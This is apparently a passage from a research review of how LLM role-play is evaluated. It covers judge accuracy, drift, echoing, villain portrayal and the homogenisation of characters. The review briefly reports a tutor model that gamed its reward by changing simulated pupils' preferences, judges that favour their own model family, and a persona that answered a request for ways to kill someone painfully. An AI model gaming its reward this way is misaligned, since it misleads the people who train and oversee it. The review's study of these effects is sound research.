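Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the judges themselves in *PersonaEval*. They argue that a judge cannot assess how well somebody plays a part if it cannot tell who is speaking. Each question gives two turns of dialogue and names the first speaker. The judge is given profiles of four candidates for the second speaker and has to divide its confidence among them.

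The dialogues come from human sources: 26,208 from 771 English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays, and 699 from a video series in which experts explain a subject at five levels, from a child's to another expert's. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates are the characters whose profiles most resemble the correct character's. The team then removed replies of under 25 tokens and questions on which Qwen-max, a commercial model, assigned more than half of its confidence to the right answer. This filtering reduced the set from about 110,000 questions to 28,565.

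Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models, at 68.8%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0%. GPT-4o, which many role-play studies use as their judge, scored 40.9%; guessing would give about 25%. Twenty volunteers, all undergraduates or doctoral students, averaged 90.8%.

The two percentages come from different questions. The volunteers answered only fifty, which the team drew from those that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. The team calls this choice conservative because people did well where a strong model did badly. The result shows that people can see something DeepSeek-R1 missed, but not that they would score 90.8% on the full set, because questions that mislead one model may be easy for a reader in some particular way. Forty-five of the fifty came from novels, so the human figure is in effect a figure for English novels. On the three from screenplays,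 the volunteers gave 36 right answers out of 60 (60%), about what Gemini scored on all the screenplay questions, though three questions are too few to settle much.

Some of the questions are also faulty. The paper prints one from *A Storm of Swords* whose answer key gives Tywin Lannister, although the paper's own analysis explains why the speaker must be Tyrion. Tywin is also listed twice among the candidates. Another question, whose correct answer is Tom Sawyer, lists Huckleberry Finn twice, once as Huck. A judge that understood every passage would still score below 100% because of the wrong answer in the key.

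A more basic objection is that judges are normally told who is speaking, so they can assess whether a reply fits the character without picking the speaker from a list. But one of the printed errors suggests that identifying a speaker and judging fit are similar skills. Harry Potter complains about Ron, and Ron answers with a line from the novel. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 75% probability that the speaker was Hermione and 10% that it was Ron, partly because it found the tone too measured for Ron. A judge with that idea of Ron would presumably mark down his dialogue in the novel as out of character, even if it knew he was speaking.

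Showing the judge a few solved examples raised its accuracy somewhat, but taking a majority vote over several of its answers hardly helped. Two commercial models that ByteDance had fine-tuned to play characters were less accurate judges than the general models they came from, which suggests that a student model may be unreliable at grading its own dialogues.

The newest models in the comparison date from mid-2025, and the best of them scored twice as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini's top two choices included the right speaker in 92.6% of cases. Today's models would very likely beat 68.8%. The best evidence on newer judges comes from a different test.

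### Judging by task, stance and style

Li and colleagues, writing in August 2026, think that a single overall score makes it easy for the judge to reward a fluent, helpful reply that doesn't suit the character. Their method, PRISM, divides the assessment into task framing (what the reply is meant to get done), interpersonal stance (how the speaker treats the other person) and linguistic style. The division comes from systemic functional linguistics, which studies language by what speakers use it to do.

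For each dimension the judge sees three descriptions in random order. For the stance of a very agreeable person, A is warm and accommodating, B is mixed or hard to read, and C is blunt and hard-edged. PRISM doesn't ask for a mark. It reads off how strongly the judge model favours each description, as a log-score s, and converts the three scores into shares that add up to 1. The share for A on dimension d is

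$$q_d = \frac{e^{s_d(A)}}{e^{s_d(A)} + e^{s_d(B)} + e^{s_d(C)}}$$

and the fidelity score is the average of the three shares, one for each dimension.

If a model playing Rennie replied, "I appreciate your concern, but I do have some reservations about the medical profession", the task share might be 0.8, because he is turning down help. The stance share might be 0.2, because the courtesy is wrong for him, and the style share 0.05, because the phrasing is even less like him. The average would be 0.35, and the separate numbers show where the fault lies. But the average weights all three equally, so a reply that got the task and stance right could score well in entirely the wrong voice. PRISM also doesn't check facts, so it wouldn't detect Rennie calling his wife by the wrong name.

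The team tested judges on groups of replies in which only one fitted the profile. In the easy set, the wrong replies were written for the opposite personality, such as low openness instead of high. In the hard set, they were written for a different trait, such as agreeableness instead of extraversion. The table gives results on the hard set, in per cent.

| Judge | Pairs in the right order | Right reply above all the wrong ones |
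|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, holistic mark | 71.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, holistic mark | 77.0 | 40.9 |
| GPT-5.4, holistic mark | 78.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.4, told to consider the three dimensions first | 79.1 | 46.6 |
| Human raters, holistic mark (50 groups) | 90.5 | 75.0 |

A small open model with PRISM is far ahead of GPT-5.4 on the strict measure (last column) but barely ahead on the pairwise measure (middle column). Most of the discrepancy comes from ties. When a judge gives 4 to both the right reply and a wrong one, the pairwise measure counts half a success and the strict measure counts a failure. Whole-number marks tie very often, while PRISM's fractional marks almost never do. One judge, a Llama model giving holistic marks, scored 3.9% on the strict measure, where ordering the three replies at random would succeed a third of the time. It still ordered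 58% of pairs correctly, so it scored low because it so often gave replies the same mark, not because it preferred the wrong ones.

PRISM's finer scale helps a developer who wants to pick the best of several candidate replies for a dataset, because it leaves fewer ties. The pairwise gain of about nine points for Qwen is fairer evidence that the judge assesses character better. Nobody knows whether GPT-5.4 would gain as much, because PRISM needs a model's internal probabilities and the team ran it only on open models.

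GPT-5.4 ordered 98.5% of pairs correctly on the easy set, so a current judge can tell a personality from its opposite almost every time. Its trouble with the hard set is partly due to the questions. In the printed example, a writer has finished her book and thanks the friend who helped. The correct reply for a highly agreeable person is full of gratitude. The "wrong" reply, written for an extravert, also thanks him and offers to take him out to dinner, which an agreeable person might well do. Human raters agreed only moderately on the hard set, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

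### When related models write, filter and grade

A judge's errors do more damage when models have also produced what it judges. *Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared famous and invented characters, using models at nearly every step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed fan-site pages into profiles of the famous characters. For the invented ones, Claude rejected implausible combinations of attributes such as age and occupation, GPT-oss-120B wrote stories about the combinations that passed, and Claude condensed the stories into profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the scenes. GPT-4o sorted the characters into moral and immoral, then graded the performances.

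In the team's checks, three graduate students agreed with GPT-4o's moral labels on 40 profiles 90% of the time, and human ratings of the performances followed the same trends as GPT-4o's. However, in the first version of the paper, only two of the five models that played the characters in group scenes scored significantly higher with invented characters than with famous ones. These were GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and GPT-oss-120B had written the invented characters' stories. This may be a coincidence, or models may be better at playing characters invented by a model from their own family.

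Suppose a generator makes Rennie too polite, and a filter and a judge from the same model family share that bias. The filter keeps the reply in the training set and the judge gives it a 4, but neither approval is independent evidence that the reply fits the character. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which judges favoured text from their own model family. OpenCharacter's results carry a similar risk, because GPT-4o both wrote the training profiles and scored the final test.

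Choosing a judge from another company removes the favouritism but doesn't correct for any habits that most chat models share, probably including politeness. Filtering hard on such a judge's scores could also make the remaining replies more alike. Avoiding this circularity requires evidence from outside the models. *PersonaEval* uses dialogue written by people, with a known speaker. The PRISM tests use a mismatch that the researchers built in, though the dinner invitation shows that a built-in mismatch isn't always a real one.

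### Famous and invented characters

Cheng and colleagues compared existing role-play models on 20 famous characters and 20 ordinary ones from their novels, and the models were clearly better at the famous ones. This may be because the models' training data includes a great deal about famous characters such as Harry Potter but nothing about ordinary ones such as Donald Rennie. Another possible explanation is that well-known characters tend to have fuller and sharper profiles.

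Jun and colleagues separated the two by giving all their characters, 109 famous and 102 invented, the same kind of profile, with around 700 words across 38 fields ranging from appearance to moral standards. In single-question interviews from PersonaGym, famous characters still scored slightly higher with all five models, and the widest gap was 4.63 against 4.45 out of 5. In group scenes from CoSER, a benchmark in which models play several characters through a longer conversation, the advantage disappeared. The gap shrank as scenes grew from 6 turns to 24, mostly because the famous characters got worse.

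In a revised version of the study, the team paired each famous character with the most similar invented one and swapped only their personal attributes, such as name, age, origin and appearance, which barely changed the scores. It also made little difference whether the profile was in labelled fields or ordinary prose. So a famous name probably helps most when the profile is thin, as it was for Ditto's students. The profile is the only source of information about an invented character, but 700 words seem to be enough to make up nearly all of the difference between invented and famous characters.

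A character's motives made a much larger difference. The team had a model rewrite every field except the personal attributes to make moral characters immoral and immoral characters moral. Making characters immoral lowered CoSER scores by about 20 points with each of the two models tested, while making them moral raised scores by only 2 to 3 points. This difference suggests that rewriting itself lowers scores, perhaps by making profiles less coherent. If that effect is equal in both directions, it accounts for roughly 9 points, and the change in morality for roughly 12.

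The effect also varies by profile field. The researchers labelled each field of the existing profiles as moral or immoral, then tracked the scores as scenes included more characters who were immoral in that field. Scores hardly changed for personality fields, so a model can play someone cold or anxious about as well as someone warm or calm. They fell most steeply for goals and moral standards, with relationships and abilities in between. This is a reason to keep personality and values separate in the definition of fidelity. A model should have no trouble playing Rennie as stubborn, but it would probably struggle if he wanted to ruin his neighbours.

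### Villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest study of this problem in *Too Good to be Bad*. They took scenes from novels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each character to one of four moral levels. The full collection has few villains, so they built a test of 800 characters with 200 at each level. They gave each model the character's profile and the scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor. The table shows the average scores across all the models.

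| Level | Share of the full collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Most of the 0.59-point fall (0.43 points) comes between the second level and the third, where characters change from well-meaning to self-serving. Outright malice lowers the score only a little further. Rewording the prompt in the first or third person didn't change the pattern, and neither did letting the model reason before it answered.

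How large the fall is depends on the scoring rule. LLM judges list each inconsistency and give it a severity from 1 to 5. If D is the total of these deductions, Dₘ the largest of them and T the number of turns the character speaks, the score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

Making a character's worst fault one point more severe lowers the score by 0.6, almost exactly the average gap between paragons and villains. Four fewer turns of speech would lower it by the same amount, so some of the gap might reflect how much each type of character talks.

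Among the villains, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the heaviest average penalties. Cruelty was easier for the models to portray, with an average of 3.33. Yi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a scene from a fantasy novel in which two schemers, Maeve and Erawan, meet outside his tower. In the original, she changes shape and tries to seduce her way in. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a wary exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve call Erawan a fool while he raged and threatened to send her home in pieces. The judges deducted 8 points from GLM-4.6's version and 16 from Claude's.

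This is only one scene, and the researchers chose it. Their list of the easiest and hardest villains partly supports the idea that openly aggressive villains are easier to play. Begbie, the violent and impulsive thug of *Trainspotting*, is among the easiest. But some cruel and violent characters are among the hardest, and a few manipulators are easy.

Deceit is also hard to judge. Suppose a man called Alec Strang visits Rennie hoping to buy his cottage for half its value. A competent swindler would admire the garden and ask how Jean used to keep it. Those lines would seem kind to anyone who didn't know his plan. A judge that looked for visible malice would give a higher score to a Strang who threatened the old man with lawyers. If a chat model writes Strang's lines for a training set and a judge like that filters them, the student will learn to play swindlers as openly hostile.

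### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues blame weaker portrayals of villains on safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate and so might suppress the traits a deceitful character needs. They point out that the Claude models, known for strict safety training, rank near the top for general chat but only tenth to sixteenth out of eighteen for villains. But a model that is only moderately good at every role can also rank low on villains, so the drop in its score from paragons to villains is a better test. The Claude models dropped by 0.64 to 0.81 points, depending on version and settings, which overlaps with the ranges for Grok 4 Fast (0.72 to 0.75) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.59 to 0.67).

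Loyal characters also received heavier penalties than cruel ones at every level where both occur, although safety training doesn't discourage loyalty. Even loyal paragons, at 3.43, did worse than cruel villains.

Jun and colleagues ran a better test by following one model through its training. They used OLMo 3.1, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages. One copy had been fine-tuned on example replies. The next had also gone through preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely. The average gap in CoSER scores between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 points in the first copy to 7.6 in the second. Character fidelity scores rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral ones. Most of that gap remained after a later round of training on tasks with checkable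 answers, such as mathematics.

This is good evidence that preference training made one model worse at portraying villains. It doesn't show that the safety examples in that training were the cause, because a general preference for pleasant, helpful replies could have the same effect. It also doesn't explain the 4.5-point gap that existed beforehand. The earlier copy had already learnt to answer as an assistant, so its gap may come from the same pressure at an earlier stage. The researchers say that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write.

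If weak skill were the whole explanation, the model would have no better villain to offer. The same team found that it often does. They ran the model twice for each word, once with the full profile and once with a cleaned version that left out the immoral fields. They then exaggerated the difference. If z is the list of scores the model gives to possible next words,

$$\tilde{z} = z_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{clean}})$$

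with α set to 1. Words that the immoral fields made more likely became more likely still. Without any further training, the fidelity of immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral Small.

In a variant of the experiment, the team exaggerated all the profile fields concerned with values, good or bad. With Qwen3-8B, the overall average for moral characters stayed at about 25, while the average for immoral ones rose from 18.9 to 21.1. This suggests that a judge comparing replies with a profile does not give higher scores for exaggerating just any part of it. The model seems to have understated the immoral fields in particular.

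A shortage of examples explains models' poor portrayal of villains less well than the villains' 2.6% share of the collection suggests. Egoists are more common in the collection than paragons, yet models play them half a point worse. The collection isn't a model's training data, but both draw on novels, which have many selfish characters. A direct test would be to add villain dialogues to a student model's training data in controlled amounts, keep the preference training unchanged, and see whether the gap in scores closes.

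Separating morality from skill would require characters who lie for good reasons, such as a woman hiding refugees from the police. Like Strang, she has to keep a false story straight and sound sincere. If models play her well and him badly, the obstacle is the purpose of the lie, and if they play both badly, it is lying itself. The villain study comes closest to this test with its manipulative characters. Those who were flawed but good drew an average penalty of 3.06, compared with 3.42 for the egoists and 3.39 for the villains. This suggests that the purpose is the obstacle, but only six of the manipulative characters were flawed but good.

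## Consistency: whether the character stays the same

A consistent character stays the same within and between conversations, but does not have to be predictable. Donald Rennie can change the subject, lose his temper or recall something he has never mentioned before. But if he answers in five words one day and five paragraphs the next, something should have happened to explain the change.

A character can be consistently wrong, because consistency depends on whether the replies agree with each other, not with the profile. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ethan Thompson. According to his profile, he grew up in Wisconsin and is a sustainability coordinator at a brewery there. In his first line he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. He then describes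 a cliff rescue and five years with his charity, so most of his later lines agree with this false start. An LLM judge that compared each line separately with the profile marked the first two as contradictions and passed the other three.

The team scores dialogues in three ways. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a character's lines that fit the profile, so it is really a measure of fidelity. For question-and-answer consistency, the model answers multiple-choice questions about its character as the conversation goes on, and the judge checks the answers against the profile. Only line-to-line consistency compares the character with himself:

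$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

The character's lines are r₁ to r_T, and J is 1 if the judge finds two lines compatible and 0 if they conflict. Because of the minimum, a line that conflicts with any earlier line scores 0. If Rennie speaks five lines, calls himself an only child in the second and mentions his brother in the fifth, then lines two to four each score 1 and line five scores 0. His overall score is the average of those four, 0.75.

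As conversations grew longer, characters played by two small models, from Meta and Mistral, matched their profiles less closely, but their lines became more consistent with each other. The researchers suggest that lines that depart from the profile generally agree with each other, as most of Ethan's did.

A character can also score well by repeating herself. In one printed dialogue that got a perfect score for matching the profile, a social work student called Anaís García chats with a chef. All five of her lines are about food bringing people together, and two begin by thanking him for his interest in her story. A consistent character keeps the same past, opinions and way of talking, but what she says should change as the other person says new things.

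### Drift and echoing

Drift is a gradual departure from the assigned character during a conversation. In echoing, one model takes on the role or manner of the other. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) includes a dialogue in which a client who feels overwhelmed by financial planning talks to a sympathetic listener. By its second turn the client is giving the advice, asking "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later it assures the listener, "I'm here for you."

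*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model takes on the other party's role when models negotiate as customers and sellers of hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. In one conversation, the customer confirmed its own booking and told the hotel, "We look forward to welcoming you". Across more than 2,500 conversations, the echoing rate ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the type of sale. The exact levels are uncertain, because GPT-4o, the main judge, found echoing in 28% of a comparison sample and GPT-4.1 found it in 46%. Echoing began at about the eighth turn on average. The team counted it only in conversations that ended in a deal, so a developer who kept every dialogue that reached its goal would have kept all the echoing ones they counted.

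Characters drift partly because the conversation grows while the profile stays the same size. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research suggesting that the profile influences the next reply less as other text accumulates. Drift can also happen when a model talks with a human, but a person will usually object if a hotel guest starts talking like the receptionist, while a second model often plays along. Once Rennie has offered a visitor some kindly advice, both models continue from text that includes it, so each later slip has more precedent.

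Both models were also trained as helpful assistants. Playing a seller or an adviser is closer to that role than playing a customer or a client, and in all three kinds of sale the customers did most of the echoing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) argues similarly that without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever training has reinforced most. It also describes an early experiment in which a Llama 2 model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds.

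Reasoning before each reply helped little in the sales conversations, where models that reasoned echoed 32.8% of the time and the others 37.7%. Telling customers outright that the hotel's success was not their concern didn't stop the echoing either, and Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in at least 64% of conversations under every prompt. Making the GPT and Claude models state their role at the start of each reply cut the rate to 9%. Automatically inserting a cruder reminder into the model's own earlier turns backfired, because the model took the reminder for something it had said and began writing it into its replies.

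### Relabelling the conversation

Luo and Laban built SPASM to generate long dialogues without these failures. A program draws a character's age, job, city, emotional state, manner and reason for talking from lists. One model call rejects implausible combinations, and another writes a profile from each of the rest. A client model then plays the character and talks to a responder model until another model classifies the conversation as finished. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus each played both roles, giving nine pairings. Each pairing used 500 characters, with ten conversations per character, for a total of 45,000 conversations.

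The main idea concerns the labels on past turns. A chat model has learnt to write the turns marked "assistant" in reply to those marked "user". If two models share one transcript, the labels can suit only one of them. Suppose the visitor's lines carry the label "assistant" and Rennie's carry "user". The model that has to write Rennie's next line reads the visitor's lines as its own, and may carry on as the visitor. SPASM instead stores each line with its speaker's identity, and relabels the history for whichever model i is about to speak:

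$$\text{label}_i(s) = \begin{cases}\text{self} & \text{if speaker } s = i\\ \text{partner} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The words and their order stay the same. With ordinary histories, human annotators found echoing in these percentages of conversations:

| Model playing the character | GPT-4o-mini responds | DeepSeek responds | Qwen responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 63 | 57 |
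| DeepSeek | 12 | 41 | 24 |
| Qwen | 9 | 33 | 19 |

With relabelled histories, they found none in any pairing.

According to the paper's text, the annotators read every relabelled conversation but, for ordinary histories, only 50 random ones per pairing. The caption of the results table instead describes the human rates as a check on conversations that an LLM judge had already flagged. That can't be true of the ordinary histories, because the annotators found more echoing than the judge did in eight of the nine pairings. With samples of 50, the 82% could easily be off by ten points, and the 9% is four or five conversations.

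The judge also flagged between 3% and 24% of the relabelled conversations, and the annotators rejected every flag. On ordinary histories, 97% of its flags had been correct, but its reported accuracy implies that about 86% of the conversations in that test contained echoing, which left few opportunities for false alarms. If the caption is right about the relabelled conversations, nobody looked for echoing that the judge had missed. Even so, most of the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

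They don't show that relabelling cures echoing in general. In the sales experiment by Shekkizhar and colleagues, each model's history already marked that model's earlier turns as "assistant", and echoing still reached 70%. Confusing labels probably caused most of the echoing in SPASM's ordinary histories, but models can evidently swap roles even when the labels are clear.

Relabelling had less effect on drift. To measure drift, Luo and Laban ask the character three questions before the conversation, about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation. They repeat the questions during the conversation, using a separate copy of the model so that the answers don't influence what follows. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a is the embedding of the answer before the conversation and b that of a later one, then

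$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. Rennie is first asked how he copes and says, "Keep busy. Weather passes," which has the embedding (4, 3). Ten turns later he says, "I find it helps to talk things through," which has the embedding (5, 0). The top of the fraction is 4 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 20, and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25. The cosine is 0.8, so the drift is 0.2.

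Luo and Laban compared drift only where one model played both sides, using 50 characters with three conversations each. Relabelling lowered drift by 0.006 to 0.042. The largest reduction, for GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress, would take Rennie from 0.2 to about 0.16. It was fairly large relative to the spread of the scores, at three quarters of a standard deviation. For motivation, the reduction was 0.008 with Qwen and 0.006 with DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek result could easily be due to chance.

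The measure compares a character with his own first answers, so it doesn't detect errors that were already in those answers. If Rennie had praised doctors before the conversation and kept praising them, his drift would be zero.

### A stable character or a template

Using the same dataset, Luo and Laban embedded everything the character said in each conversation and measured the distances between the embeddings. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides, conversations by the same character were only 0.09 apart on average, against 0.50 for different characters. The gap is more striking because the paper's appendix defines the 0.50 as the distance to the most similar other character. Each character's ten conversations were nearly the same in meaning, if not in wording, which could be good or bad.

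Having one model on both sides is only part of the reason. The figure was 0.18 when DeepSeek played both sides and 0.16 when Qwen did. When GPT-4o-mini was the responder, it was 0.08 or 0.09, whichever model played the character. When GPT-4o-mini played the character and DeepSeek responded, it rose to 0.34. The responder seems to matter most. This makes sense, because a visitor who always reacts the same way will keep hearing the same things from Rennie.

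Each SPASM profile includes the reason for the conversation, so one client may talk about a pension ten times and another about a divorce. Some of the distance between characters must come from these subjects and would remain even if all the clients had the same personality. Repeating the same subject also makes some similarity between one client's conversations unavoidable.

A better test would put the character in different situations. Rennie could meet a neighbour worried about his hand, a stranger who wants to buy the cottage, and a child who asks how the lamp worked. His history, short sentences and opinion of doctors should stay the same, but his mood and choice of subject should change, and he might never mention Jean to the child. If he talks to all three visitors about his hand, Jean's cough and the wind, he is a template. SPASM's conversations can't distinguish a consistent character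 from a template, because each character brings the same problem to the same kind of responder every time.

Small distances don't show that the facts agree either, because one mention of a brother in Aberdeen would hardly move the embedding of a whole conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues' scores could detect such a contradiction within a conversation, but they leave consistency across several sessions to later research. A large distance between characters is also weak evidence that they differ as people. That difference has to be measured across a whole population of characters.

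### Where drifting characters go

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that a character that drifts mostly turns back into the default assistant. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, through conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user's turns came from a fixed list, so there was no second model to echo. In some conversations these turns were interview questions about the character, and in others they were real users' requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

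To test the effect of length, the team cut each conversation at ten points, including the start, and asked the same test questions after each cut. Knowledge, style and staying in character all declined as the history grew, and faster when the user had been asking for practical help. The characters' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the intended traits and towards those of the same model with no character. A program that looked for word patterns distinguishing the character's answers from the plain model's found 41% fewer after the full conversation than at the start. Larger models also declined, but less.

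Even the longest conversation filled less than three quarters of its model's context window, so running out of room did not cause the decline. However, the conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats. Most training dialogues are far shorter, so they should contain only the beginning of this decline.

The characters' refusals also changed. When asked how to kill someone painfully, Gemma 3 as Lestat discussed pressure points if it had no conversation history, but refused outright after 102 rounds. A developer may welcome the refusal, but it came from the model's assistant persona rather than Lestat's character.

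The assistant can drift as well. Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant lies near one end of the main direction along which a model's roles differ, and used this to track drift during conversations. They subtracted the model's average internal activity over all the other roles from its average as the assistant. A reply's position on the resulting "assistant axis" shows how close the model is to its default. They tested three open models without a profile in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the users. The models stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing tasks but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's own nature.

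When told to be an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after the researchers pushed its activity away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often made the models write mystical or theatrical prose. The axis measures how far a model is from the assistant, not which character it is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, so Rennie could turn into a ghost without his position changing much.

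The two studies seem to find drift in opposite directions, perhaps because their users sent different kinds of messages. In the axis study, the content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Practical requests kept the model near the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular voice drew it away. A hundred rounds of recipes and travel plans would then pull Lestat towards that persona, and a grieving user would pull the assistant away from it. Earlier messages must also matter, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked the same final questions after short and long histories, and the characters still faded in the longer conversations.

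Models can drift from the assistant character even during practical work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. A few drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Fifteen turns may have been too few for Lu and colleagues to see this drift.

Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. If h is the model's internal activity at some point, v the axis and τ the minimum, the program replaces h with

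$$h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. If v has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, this adds 2 units in the assistant's direction; at 6 it changes nothing. Capping cut harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability. Used on Rennie, it would make him more like the assistant. The formula also works in reverse, as a maximum, which could stop him from sliding into the assistant's range but wouldn't make him a lighthouse keeper.

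### Rewarding a character for staying the same

Abdulhai and colleagues tried to train a model not to drift. They focused on characters that simulate people, such as patients who begin a session depressed and are cheerful a few turns later. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on generated dialogues, then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding each line for its prompt-to-line consistency as judged by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

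In new conversations, this score was 58.5% higher than the original model's for a chat partner, 20.6% higher for a student and 37.6% higher for a patient. These must be relative gains, because the chat partner started at about 0.62 out of 1, and a relative rise of 58.5% would take it to about 0.98. The score also stayed high in conversations of up to 60 lines. Fine-tuning alone did less well.

The reward scores each line separately on how well it fits the profile. It doesn't discourage characters from contradicting details they made up earlier, or from saying much the same thing in every turn, as Anaís did, and it may even encourage repetition. The untrained Llama model's dialogue was more varied than Mistral's but scored lower, and the researchers suggest that richness and stability may conflict.

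The judge also makes mistakes. In a printed conversation about Zeus, it more than once marks a pupil's line as a contradiction after commenting that the line suits his way of learning. The conversation scores 0.4, though the judge's comments identify no fault in it. On this measure, the judge's verdicts matched people's about 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the role. The same kind of score served as both reward and test, so some of the gain could come from learning what this judge scores highly, although the researchers report that human ratings also improved.

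A harder problem is that people change for good reasons. If a neighbour sits with Rennie for an hour, admits that she was frightened of hospitals herself, and persuades him to let a nurse look at his hand, his change of mind is believable. But the judge compares "All right, send her round" with a profile describing him as distrustful of doctors, without seeing the conversation that persuaded him. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes like this. A judge that read the whole conversation could check whether anything had caused the change, and so distinguish a patient who recovers for a reason from one who is suddenly cured by the second turn.

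### What inconsistent dialogues teach a student

Luo and Laban warn that drift contaminates training data, but they didn't test how by training a student model on drifted dialogues. The training loss gives some idea of the effect. If Rennie is gruff for ten turns and courteous for the next ten, the student lowers its loss by predicting that shift, so it learns that a long conversation with this profile ends in courtesy. Mixing short and long dialogues, as KuaiRP's developers did, helps only if the late turns are still in character.

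Contradictions between dialogues have a different effect. Suppose that when visitors ask about his family, Rennie has a brother in half of his dialogues and is an only child in the other half. The loss is lowest when the student assigns each answer a probability of one half. Within a conversation, the first answer guides later ones, so the student may never contradict itself in front of the same visitor, but it will still tell different visitors different things.

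Echoed dialogues could do the most damage when they are used to train practice partners. If a worried client starts giving advice in a training dialogue, the student model learns that worried clients give advice, and a trainee counsellor practising with it would then be counselled by the simulated client. A developer could cut each dialogue off before the first faulty line, but faults tend to come late, so this would leave few examples of how a character should sound after a long conversation.

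The closest thing to direct evidence concerns the model that talks to the simulated character. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an attempt to train a tutor model on simulated pupils, each with a preferred way of learning. The pupils were too easily persuaded to prefer whatever was easiest to teach, and the tutor learnt to earn its reward by changing their preferences.

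## Homogenised characters: what is lost and how it is measured

Homogenisation is the loss of difference between characters that should differ. It is a property of a set of characters, so a judge who reads only Donald Rennie's dialogues cannot detect it.

Suppose a developer writes profiles for a hundred people who live around Skerry Head. Each profile includes a rating, from 1 to 5, of how readily the person trusts strangers. A model plays all hundred and answers a questionnaire about trust for each, and every score matches the profile. In the dialogues, however, all hundred characters make the same dry jokes at their own expense. When a visitor is upset, they all repeat his trouble back to him, tell him that anyone would feel the same, and suggest what to do next.

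None of this conflicts with the profiles, because they do not mention humour or comforting. Any one of the hundred characters could well be like this, but it is implausible that all of them are. The questionnaire missed the problem because it covered only the trait the developer had thought to vary. Adding a line about humour to each profile might fix the jokes, but a profile cannot cover everything, and the model may fill in whatever is left out in the same way for every character.

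The way of comforting in this example is based on results from *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which compared how three models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts. Annotators marked each phrase with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, advice or self-disclosure. Depending on the model, 88% to 92% of replies began with paraphrase and reassurance, in either order, followed by advice, information or more paraphrase. The same sequence appeared in 61% of the human replies. About 17% of the human replies mentioned a similar experience of the writer's own, and none of the models' did.

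The researchers found the sequence by searching these same replies, which somewhat inflates the match. The models also wrote as themselves, so the study doesn't show that a model playing a character would comfort people this way. Readers rated the models' replies as more empathic than the human ones, so a judge who scored such replies one at a time would have no reason to object to them.

Whether a shared trait counts as a loss depends on what the characters are for. A novelist might want everyone in a village to share a sense of humour. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only in a stated context, so anyone measuring it has to specify which differences matter and how to score them. Most researchers use the variation among real people as their standard, because the characters' profiles, though the obvious choice, leave out so much.

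### Templates, caricature and mode collapse

A single character can be templated, as Anaís García was with her five lines about food. A hundred characters could each follow a different formula and still be easy to tell apart. They could also share a habit, such as comforting people with the same steps in the same order, without any of them repeating a sentence.

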